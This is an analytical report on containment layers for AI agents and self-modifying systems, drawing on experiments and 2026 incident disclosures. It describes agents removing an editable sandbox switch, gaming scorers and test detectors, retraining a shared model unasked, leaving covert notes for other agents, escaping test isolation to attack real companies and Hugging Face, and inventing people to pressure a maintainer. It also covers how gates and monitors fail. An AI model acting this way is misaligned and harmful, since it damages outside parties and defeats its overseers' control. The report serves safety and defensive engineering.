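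Software may also ignore a setting. Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026) reports that Claude Code now starts in manual mode even if a project's own settings files tell it to skip permission prompts. This prevents a downloaded project from turning off the user's protection, and an agent from doing the same by editing those files. The change is safe, but it could surprise someone whose unattended jobs depended on the old behaviour. Ignoring a setting that restricted the agent would be worse, because the agent would have more freedom than its owner expected.

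Failures are easier to correct when they are visible. GitHub (2026) designed the sandbox in its Copilot app so that the agent's shell stops with an error if the operating system cannot enforce the requested limits. If the shell continued without the sandbox, it would look normal to the user. But the sandbox is off by default, so this safeguard protects only people who turn it on.

These examples suggest that administrators should test a policy by attempting a harmless action that it should block, as Toyoda and colleagues did before each run. A blocked action shows that the rule has reached the software and works there, which a syntax check can't show because it only tests whether the settings file is readable.

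### What the checks cost their users

Every false block interrupts useful work. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration work, using only runs whose actions Tether could model.

| Check | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
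|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

With its default rules, auto mode blocked 35.3 per cent of harmless runs in one benchmark and 5.7 per cent in the other, a large difference that the average hides. Giving the model Tether's policy reduced false blocks but also let more attacks through. Auto mode's verdict on the same run could also change between attempts.

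Tether's results probably overstate how well it would work elsewhere. The researchers used a language model to draft the policy, tried each draft on benchmark runs, and revised it until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. They also listed the files and hosts each task needed. The agents in recorded runs also could not react to a refusal.

The number of false blocks also depends on what the policy was meant to forbid. In 50 of Tether's 74 cases, the agent tried to change protected files although the task did not call for it. In another seven, it contacted an unlisted host. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct. In the remaining 17, about 1 per cent of harmless runs, the agent searched many files at once, and Tether treated it as having read the secret ones.

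A system can ask the user for permission instead of refusing. If Tether asked at the same rate, someone who gave an agent 20 harmless tasks a day would get about one unnecessary question a day. That frequency seems tolerable, but almost all the questions would concern harmless work. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether caught every attack, 10,000 runs would produce 10 justified questions and about 465 unnecessary ones. A user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it.

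Some users skip permission prompts altogether. Copilot has an option for this, popularly called "yolo mode", and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains how administrators can disable it. Users then see the prompts but may still answer them without careful thought. Fixed rules that allow routine actions and refuse clearly forbidden ones can leave users fewer decisions to make.

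Besides the interruptions, Tether's tracing slowed the experiments considerably, though Sistla and colleagues expect faster tracing software to help. Writing policies also takes time. They point out that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

### Who can change the fixed layer

The agent must not be able to change the fixed layer, but developers need to repair bugs like those that Xiong and colleagues found, and administrators need to revise rules that block legitimate work. Changes elsewhere in the system can also require an update to the layer. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a routine operating-system upgrade could leave a machine without a working check.

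Anyone who can make these changes can also weaken the layer, by mistake or on purpose. The trusted base therefore includes the people who approve updates, their accounts and the systems that deliver the updates. An agent that obtained an administrator's credentials could change the rules without exploiting a flaw in the gate.

GitHub's central settings show how long this chain can be. *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (GitHub, 2026) explains that a business keeps its policy file in a private repository, and Copilot fetches the file when a user logs in and every hour after that. An administrator can tighten a rule for the whole company with one edit, though some clients may follow the old rule for up to an hour. A harmful edit would spread just as quickly. The policy depends on everyone who can approve changes to that repository, and on GitHub's servers and client software.

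GitHub (2026) accepts policy settings from the central file in the repository, a company's device-management system, and files on individual computers. The device-management settings take precedence over the central file, which takes precedence over the files on individual computers. The staff who manage employees' laptops therefore belong to the trusted base too, even if they have no access to the repository.

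GitHub (2026) encourages large companies to let employees propose changes to the policy for others to review. This lets the people who know which rules obstruct their work help improve them. But an agent using an employee's account might also be able to submit a proposal. Approval must therefore require authority that no agent has, and the reviewer must understand what the change would permit.

Tool updates need similar care. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026) describes an option that automatically updates installed plugins from approved marketplaces. This delivers security fixes quickly, but it also lets a plugin's publisher change what an approved tool does without the company using it approving each change.

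Formal proofs can make some updates to the fixed layer safer. While developing their policy, Sistla and colleagues used Lean to check that each revision still satisfied the required guarantees. This check acts as a change gate for the layer's own rules and can reject a policy edit that would let secret data leave the computer, whoever proposed it. It would miss a mistake in the guarantees themselves, and it does not cover updates to the tracing or inference code, which would still need testing and human review.

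## What self-modifying systems have done inside fixed layers

Several self-modifying systems have run long enough for their builders to publish operating records. The failures in these records have two causes. Sometimes an action got past a limit that should have stopped it. More often, the barrier held but applied a faulty test or policy, so it accepted something its designers did not want. Stronger isolation would have prevented only a few of these failures.

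### A sandbox switch that the model could edit

The earliest measurements date from 2023, when *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* described a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the version with the highest score. The researchers ran the improver on its own code for several rounds without changing the model's weights.

To test whether the rewrites would stay within a safety limit, the researchers added a sandbox that the improver switched on through a setting in its own code. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each produce 10,000 independent rewrites, then searched the text for signs that a program would run code outside the sandbox. They found such signs in 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

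The rates were slightly higher, at 0.46 and 0.17 per cent, when the code included a warning against changing the setting, though chance could explain the difference. When the models' output included a comment on removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

These figures count suspicious text rather than escapes, and the search could have missed less obvious cases and flagged harmless ones. More importantly, the switch was in the code that the models were rewriting, so the sandbox failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. The experiment measured how often models from 2023 removed a limit they could edit, so it doesn't show how well a sandbox holds when models can't edit its switch.

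Even a low rate matters in a system that rewrites itself often. At GPT-4's rate, 165 independent rewrites would have a 50% chance of including at least one that dropped the sandbox.

The researchers also gave the improver a budget for calls to the model and the scorer. When nothing strictly enforced the budget, most programs kept to it at first, but those that ignored it got better results, so the improver selected them. Some rewrites also left out the budget instructions for simplicity. The limit could therefore disappear without any model trying to remove it.

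### A perfect score that left the fault in place

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in sandboxes with strict time limits. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports no evidence that the agents behaved harmfully or maliciously, but describes one that gamed a test.

When its input became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed although it had run none. The researchers started a separate run of 150 iterations to test whether the system could modify itself to remove this fault.

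Code added a special marker to the record whenever a tool ran. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations. If it avoided them, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over three programming tasks.

One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another got the maximum of 2.0 by defeating the detection method without fixing the fault. The researchers had hidden the checking code from agents that were modifying themselves, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. Hiding it did not prevent gaming entirely, evidently because the check relied on records that the agent's own software helped produce. Infinity Machine avoids this weakness because its fixed layer records tool calls itself.

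The agent got the score without having to leave the sandbox, so the sandbox was not at fault. If nobody had noticed the change, the archive could have spread it to later agents, because high-scoring agents are more likely to become parents. But the archive also records every agent's ancestry, which lets researchers trace such a change to its origin.

### Changes that made the agent worse

Many bad self-changes involve no gaming. In the STOP experiments, repeated self-improvement raised average performance with GPT-4 but lowered it with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved performance by at least 3 per cent.

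One cause was that the test differed from the later use. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed a method that made random replacements in code. This did little harm to the short solutions in the test, but it damaged the longer improver. A change gate that had tested the new improver on programs as long as the improver might have caught the problem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine benefited from keeping an archive of old versions. Its best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, an agent's poor change to itself made further improvement harder because the damaged agent had to write the next change. The archive therefore helped by letting the system return to an earlier agent, so it didn't need to predict which changes would turn out badly.

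### Five months of Hope

Hope, the copy of Ouroboros that runs in public, has the longest record of an agent changing itself while doing other work. By 6 August 2026, it had been running for 161 days. Razzhigaev and colleagues count 1,085 self-modification commits in that time, nearly seven a day, and attribute 94.2 per cent of commits to the agent. About 3,600 people had talked to Hope by chat, voice, email and social media, and it had used $110,600 worth of model calls.

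Some changes began with complaints. For example, users noticed that Hope occasionally sent the same message twice. Hope traced the cause and added a check that stops exact duplicates. Users can point out faults, but Hope decides which ones to work on.

The review process had handled 1,522 attempted self-edits, and its recent block rate was 63.5 per cent. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not say what period "recent" covers. At that rate, only about 556 attempts would have passed, roughly half the number of commits, so the rate cannot apply to the whole period if every commit required one approved attempt. The reviewers may have become stricter, or the two totals may count different things.

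It is also unclear whether a high block rate is good, because the reviewers, which are language models, may be catching many bad changes or rejecting many good ones. A change also counts more than once if Hope revises and resubmits it after a rejection. Someone would have to examine a sample of blocked and accepted edits to find out how often the reviewers were right.

Hope keeps a register of recurring errors so it can repair their common causes. The register lists 40 kinds of error and 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 per kind. This suggests that repairs often came late or were incomplete, though the total may include recurrences from before Hope attempted a repair.

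Razzhigaev and colleagues report no recorded case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but they do not report how many times an operator tried to stop it. The result is also limited evidence about the agent's tendencies, because the supervisor handles the stop command before the agent receives it. To resist, the agent would have to interfere with the supervisor beforehand.

In one incident, nearly all the files in a working copy of the code disappeared before the agent had committed them. A rescue mechanism already in the system activated before an operator reset it. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the operator's controls separate from the agent's methods of preserving its work, though they do not describe the incident as resistance. The agent may improve its preservation methods over time, and they must never be able to delay a stop command.

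The people who built the system reported all of this evidence, which comes from one lineage. Hope itself supplied some of the paper's records and reflections. Other copies might have developed differently, and one history is not enough to estimate how likely a serious failure is.

### Barriers that leaked by accident

The barrier failures in these records were ordinary engineering mistakes, and the builders describe no deliberate attempt by an agent to get out. One failure occurred when Ouroboros was run, separately from Hope, on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for assistants. The agent's processes inherited the operator's home directory, so a retried task could leave files on the operator's desktop. The developers have since given each run its own directories. They acknowledge that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox, because a rule about where files belong does not stop a program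 from writing elsewhere.

Another fault arose during development for OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. Each run had its own virtual machine, but resetting a machine could change its network address. The agent kept using the old address, so simultaneous runs could act on the wrong machine. The developers fixed this by updating and checking the address after every reset.

Infinity Machine's original spending control had a gap too. Ganesan set a budget of $10 for one session, but a single agent run cost $7.15 and the session finished at $13.88. The session budget could block new runs but did not end one already under way. He then added the cap on each run. In a later fault, two autonomous jobs that started in the same second shared a directory. Ganesan cancelled both and changed how the system names its sessions.

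These faults show that a layer entirely outside an agent's control can still fail in situations its developers did not test. An agent that modifies itself is likely to reach more of those situations. However, an agent that does not modify itself could have triggered any of these faults, so they are not evidence that self-modification defeats barriers.

### Gamed scorers

Infinity Machine's records cover 104 agent runs on fourteen problems. In 39 runs, the agent's solution scored higher than the one it started from. Another 58 runs produced no gain, two lowered the score and five produced no valid solution. Eight of the 39 gains came wholly or partly from a fault that Ganesan later found in a scorer. The remaining 31 make up about 30 per cent of all runs.

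Agents gamed scorers in four cases, usually within one iteration of the search.

| Task | What earned credit | Ganesan's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers | A "one-parameter" network that had four further parameters written into its program as constants | Count such constants, which brings the total back to five |
| Find a larger quantum error-correcting code | An unconfirmed code, which partial credit placed above a smaller confirmed one | Give partial credit only when a candidate is close to valid |
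| Find new objects in telescope data, first scorer | Instrument glitches and large numbers of easily found double stars | Add physical limits and tests for false signals |
| Find new objects in telescope data, second scorer | 279 supposed planet transits, each with only one or two dips in a star's light | Require at least three dips and limit the credit for isolated events |

In two of these cases, the agents disclosed what they were doing. One agent listed the uncounted constants as a risk when asked what a reviewer might object to. Another wrote in its notebook that the second telescope scorer gave uncapped extra credit for events, and then submitted hundreds of them. Ganesan concludes that detecting gaming by reading the notebooks takes little effort. This method will work only as long as agents write down their reasons.

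Agents also reported mistakes they had not exploited. On a task about arranging quantum circuits, two agents reported that the checking program they were given was incomplete and crashed. The agents' capability therefore sometimes made faults in the tests easier to find.

Ganesan credits two defences with keeping the results trustworthy: private data that agents cannot see, and tests of the scorer on answers known to be correct or incorrect. Private data alone is not enough, because faulty scoring rules can inflate the public and private scores alike, as they did in the telescope task. When Ganesan repaired that task's first scorer and graded the same list of findings again, the score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the private data, a drop of about 70 per cent in each case.

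Some faults are obvious, as when rewritten programs in an early STOP experiment returned predictions in an unexpected format and the scorer calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. Subtler faults require someone to examine the runs. Razzhigaev and colleagues audited 445 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents that use a command line, and found one that had passed through an unintended shortcut. They asked the benchmark's maintainers to remove the credit for it, which lowered the score from 86.97 to 86.74 per cent.

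Contaminated tasks had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, both Ouroboros and OpenAI's Codex sometimes found the reference solution on the web or in a project's history. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed every task on which either system had done so, which changed the conclusion. On the remaining 655 tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2 per cent and Codex 59.4 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

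Such tasks give ordinary benchmark users misleading scores. A self-modifying agent could also keep the changes that helped it find the answers, because they would appear to improve its work. More generally, contaminated practice tasks can leave an agent with insecure habits that outlast the practice.

### A score that pointed the wrong way

In its autonomous mode, Infinity Machine has to check scorers that other agents wrote. Ganesan tried this mode three times, and the checks worked well in the first run. One agent chose a coding theory problem and cited a record of 215. A second agent, assigned to find faults in the task, discovered that the public record was already 223. Without that audit, the system would have rediscovered a published code and reported it as a new record.

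The second run exposed a gap. The problem was to find a smaller sorting network for 31 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order, and the best known one for this length needs 180. Fewer comparisons are better, but the agent that wrote the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order. A network with c comparisons therefore scored

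(c − 175) / (186 − 175).

A well-known network with 186 comparisons scored a perfect 1. The record network, with 180, scored 0.455, and an improvement to 179 would have scored only 0.364.

The scorer nevertheless passed every check. It counted the comparisons correctly in three valid networks and rejected five invalid ones, as well as all 23 files that the auditing agent wrote to try to get credit for invalid solutions. The auditor also assumed the scale ran the right way and reported the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that this disagreed with the recorded 0.455 but did not find out why. Another agent, working without the scorer, confirmed that the final network sorted every input.

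All these checks tested whether the scorer could recognise a valid network and count its comparisons. None compared the scores of a better and a worse network, although the valid networks already available for such a test had 180, 181 and 186 comparisons.

The mistake did not affect the result, because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report, which covers only the highest-scoring solution. Ganesan had made the same error himself on a chip-design task, but noticed it before any agent started work. A change gate with this fault would be more dangerous, because it would consistently select worse versions of the agent over better ones.

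### What the absence of escapes can show

Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read private data, but he did not search the logs systematically for such attempts. Even a complete search of Infinity Machine's 131 recorded agent runs, including those in autonomous mode and on the chip task, might have found none. If each run had the 0.42 per cent chance that STOP measured for a single rewrite by GPT-4, the probability of seeing no attempt would be about 58 per cent. A run of up to an hour is very different from a single rewrite, so this calculation shows only that 131 runs are too few to detect rare events reliably.

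The record also contains almost no evidence about the effects of self-modification. Infinity Machine's gate rejected the only self-change it graded because of its cost, so the research results and the good behaviour inside the sandbox all came from the original agent. Ganesan acknowledges that he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

### An agent that replaced its own model

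In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular studied a more consequential kind of self-change in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The study used one open-weights model, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download and alter. One instance of the model ran a coding agent, and another ran an application that the agent was responsible for maintaining. Both instances loaded their weights from the same stored copy.

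The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. It initially scored zero on a set of test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, changing the weights or deploying a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, the tests, training tools and the stored weights, and it could deploy a new version.

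The agent traced the problem to the shared model, trained the model further and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every future instance of the agent, but the agent making the repair kept its existing weights.

Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the researchers provided a clear way to fix the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The proposal is understandable, since training is a standard way to teach a model an unfamiliar language and the request didn't specify a method for getting the result.

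The new version could also include changes unrelated to the repair. Irregular showed that a model could absorb sensitive information during this kind of training and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model. A test of the query language would have detected neither change, because it would have measured only the ability the agent set out to improve.

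The fault in this experiment was in the policy. No barrier failed, because the agent used only what it had permission to use. An engineer may have good reasons to let an agent train models and deploy software. But if the agent can do both without further approval, it can replace the model that other people and agents rely on, even though nobody separately authorised that change.

A gate that checks each action in isolation would miss this, because neither step breaks a rule. Ravindran and Deochake found the same weakness in policies that lacked rules about combinations of tool calls. A gate that keeps a record of earlier actions could block the deployment of any model that has changed since its last approval. This rule is a safety property, because the forbidden deployment happens at a definite step. Enforcing it would require the fixed layer to control every route by which a new model can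 be deployed.

Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify the model and whether the modified model may be used. Fixed code can enforce the first control by withholding access to the weights or the training tools. It can also block a new model until someone approves it, but that approval depends on tests that may miss some of what the training changed. Zhang and Zhang propose suspending an agent's authority if its model changes without the user's prior permission. If several agents share a model, the suspension would have to cover every agent that loads the new weights, including those whose users never asked for a repair.

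## Incidents in which containment failed

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents being tested had acted on real systems outside their tests. Most of these agents were not modifying themselves, so the incidents are direct evidence about the containment layers but only indirect evidence about self-modification. Still, a barrier that fails to contain an unchanging agent is unlikely to do better with one that rewrites itself.

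In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats a security control, from authority failures, in which it uses its existing access for something nobody authorised. Some of the cases fit neither description well, because people had left a barrier open by mistake or made it optional.

### A test network left open

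Four of the incidents come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, the company behind the study of agents that retrained their own model, built the test environments. These should have had no internet access, and Claude was told in its prompts that they had none. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

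The agents therefore didn't need to break out of anything. The harm varied:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter that company's database.
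- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July, Anthropic considered the three cases it then knew of closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It changed its view in September, after researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck originally, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

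The training problem explains why the models caused harm once they were online, but not why they were online. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Trying to open an outside web page, a simple test like the one Toyoda and colleagues made before each run, could have exposed the mistake.

### Access broader than the task required

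The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also wanted to find out what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that barrier held. But AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

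In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

The models behaved very differently behind the same barriers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, out of its 43 attempts at the challenge (21 per cent), and one to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 attempts (about 3 per cent). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Even so, the figures suggest that an agent could become much more dangerous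 by switching to another model, with no change to the layer around it.

The tests contributed to the problem. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, and no instruction ruled out approaching real people. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a milder form of the same problem, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case. Other agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the authorities processed. Microsoft's approval rule for Azure SRE Agent would have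 caught these cases if it treated submitting a form as a write action.

### A gate that agents could skip

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a small case from April 2026 in which coding agents could avoid a check by not installing it. Meiklejohn built the check for the agents that work on his music app. It required every change to come with a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that the change worked. Over about three weeks, agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times.

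A central check rejected changes without a permit. Meiklejohn also wanted to stop such changes before they left the agent's own copy of the code, but the check for this worked only in copies where someone had installed it. The agents had little reason to install it because it didn't help with their assigned task.

Several of Meiklejohn's repairs only added more written instructions. Claude wrote most of the repairs and Meiklejohn approved them, so the agents were helping to revise the gate that governed them, much as Ouroboros can in pro mode. One repair locked everyone out, including the agent that had just made it.

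After the agents eventually complied, a change with a valid permit and passing tests still crashed nearly every page of the app. The tests checked pages while they were loading but not after they had loaded. Meiklejohn noticed the blank pages during a live concert. Restoring an older version through the gate would have taken about ten minutes, so he bypassed the gate. Operators need an emergency bypass like this, but agents must not be able to use it.

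Meiklejohn doesn't say how many changes the agents proposed in total, so the nine failures don't give a failure rate. The case does show that moving a rule from prose into code achieves little if the agent can decide whether the code runs.

### Actions outside the check

A compulsory check can also miss an action that has the same effect as the one it blocks. In some cases in Anthropic's October report, Claude got around a limit in its web-fetching tool. In others, it reached data that a website had restricted to token holders or paying users, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged all of these cases, and the submitted forms, much less severe than its earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, all of which the company notified.

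OpenAI's agents found a more consequential gap. Most were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but many could write to the same internal service, which supplied software packages. In May, agents began using credentials that OpenAI had given them to leave notes there for other agents. No check covered this use of the service. The service was an example of the first route on Lampson's 1973 list, storage that the system maintains.

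The notes outlasted the runs that produced them, and later agents read and acted on them, so they worked as a shared memory that OpenAI had never meant to provide. This is the closest any of the disclosed test incidents comes to self-modification, because the agents were changing something that shaped how later agents behaved. OpenAI cleared the notes when it rebuilt the service in early July, but it did not yet understand their significance. Within days, agents had set up a new message board.

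### Flaws in the isolation itself

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes security tests in which sandboxed agents had no direct internet access and obtained software through the same internal service. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test tasks.

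OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

The package service was part of the trusted base, although its main purpose was not security. The sandboxes could reach the service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to go online, but the isolation also depended on the service having no exploitable flaws.

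The agents had a strong incentive to look for such flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Some agents had already found the right answer by cheating but continued the attack because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it.

Training had probably strengthened these habits. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. In one training task, an agent used a flaw in the test software to copy a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the training process rewarded the agent for this. A self-modifying agent that kept whatever changes raised its score could acquire the same habits, although the agents in this case did not choose the updates to their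 weights.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

| Incident | Began | Discovered | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | January | August | Staff found test records that the first search had missed |
| Anthropic: the other three cases | April or later | 24 July | A review of old test records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI: actions on the live internet | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual data leaving a test system |
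| OpenAI: intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials, then an investigation |

In each of these cases, no barrier stopped the activity when it began. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three organisations affected by its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

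OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Even a reliable stop command depends on someone deciding to use it. At AISI, by contrast, staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

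### What the organisations changed

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its standard for security tests is now a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, which testers must verify before every evaluation. Outside testers must also confirm that each task is solvable and, before the real test, have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that might be false. Stan reports that Anthropic had switched off live internet access for its internal tests by October.

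OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and surrounds them with two separate layers of network controls. It is also adding controls to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

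AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing finer network controls and live monitoring. It relies mostly on the containment layer because it holds that good containment should not depend on whether the model tests its limits. Anthropic also wants isolation, but argues that Claude should behave well even when other layers fail. OpenAI assumes that any single control may fail, and is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for a workaround.

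Both companies have also added monitors that use language models. These monitors are neither fixed rules nor part of the agent's training. Anthropic has a live monitor that can block an action before it runs, and its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents in retrospective tests. A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they misclassified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A rule that blocks outside connections can't make this mistake, because it doesn't use the agent's reasoning as an input.

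### Whether barriers can keep up with the models

Most of these failures support the case for stronger barriers. Closing the network connection would have stopped Anthropic's four incidents, and a list of permitted destinations and operations could have stopped most of what happened at AISI. Neither measure requires the layer to be more sophisticated than the agent, since even a highly skilled model can't use a connection that doesn't exist.

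Training alone cannot yet replace containment. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful action in ten independent runs is 97 per cent. The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, because Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke this behaviour, though it is unsure how well the simulation predicts real conduct. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

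OpenAI's incident is an argument against relying on barriers, because the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about. A more skilled model can find more such flaws in the same software, so a barrier may weaken even if nobody changes it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and AISI warns that behaviour like that in its own incident could become more common.

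Proofs about action gates, such as Ray's, don't answer this objection, because they assume that every action passes through the gate and that the gate can't be tampered with. A skilled attacker would target those assumptions. An agent that runs for months and keeps notes also gets many attempts, and can start each one where the last ended.

Defenders can use the same skills. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their own models search their sandboxes for weaknesses, and can fix what the models find. OpenAI warns that this work never ends, because production systems change quickly and each change may open a new gap. Whether defenders gain the advantage therefore depends partly on how large the layer is and how often it changes. They have a realistic chance of finding every serious flaw in a small boundary that rarely changes, but a much poorer chance in a package service with many features. The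 argument from agents' growing skill is therefore strongest against designs that trust large shared services.

Training is still useful when the barrier is strong, because a model that seldom tests its limits is less likely to exploit any remaining flaw. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and standing instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But a self-modifying agent might be able to rewrite those instructions or train away its cautious habits. The fixed layer would then have to withstand breach attempts that had previously been rare.

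### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Organisations usually publish reports only when containment fails, so these cases can't show how often barriers work. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among them would be far higher.

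The search missed the January case, which was discovered later. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but it covers only one company's records, and the search would have missed an incident if either stage failed to detect the signs of it.

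Outside investigators have also had limited access. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' actions, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the first notes in May and the alert in June. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR examine records from outside the dates of Anthropic's own incidents.

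The most serious cases occurred under unusual conditions, after testers had switched off the models' safeguards and told them to attack something. Ordinary agents probably cause fewer such incidents, but the companies that use them may keep poorer records. The mix of recorded causes could also be misleading, because an open network connection is easier to recognise afterwards than a subtle flaw in the isolation.

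Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests and reported finding no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had exploited various configuration mistakes. It did not say how many runs the review covered or how often the models had tried to get out, so nobody can calculate how reliable the sandbox was.
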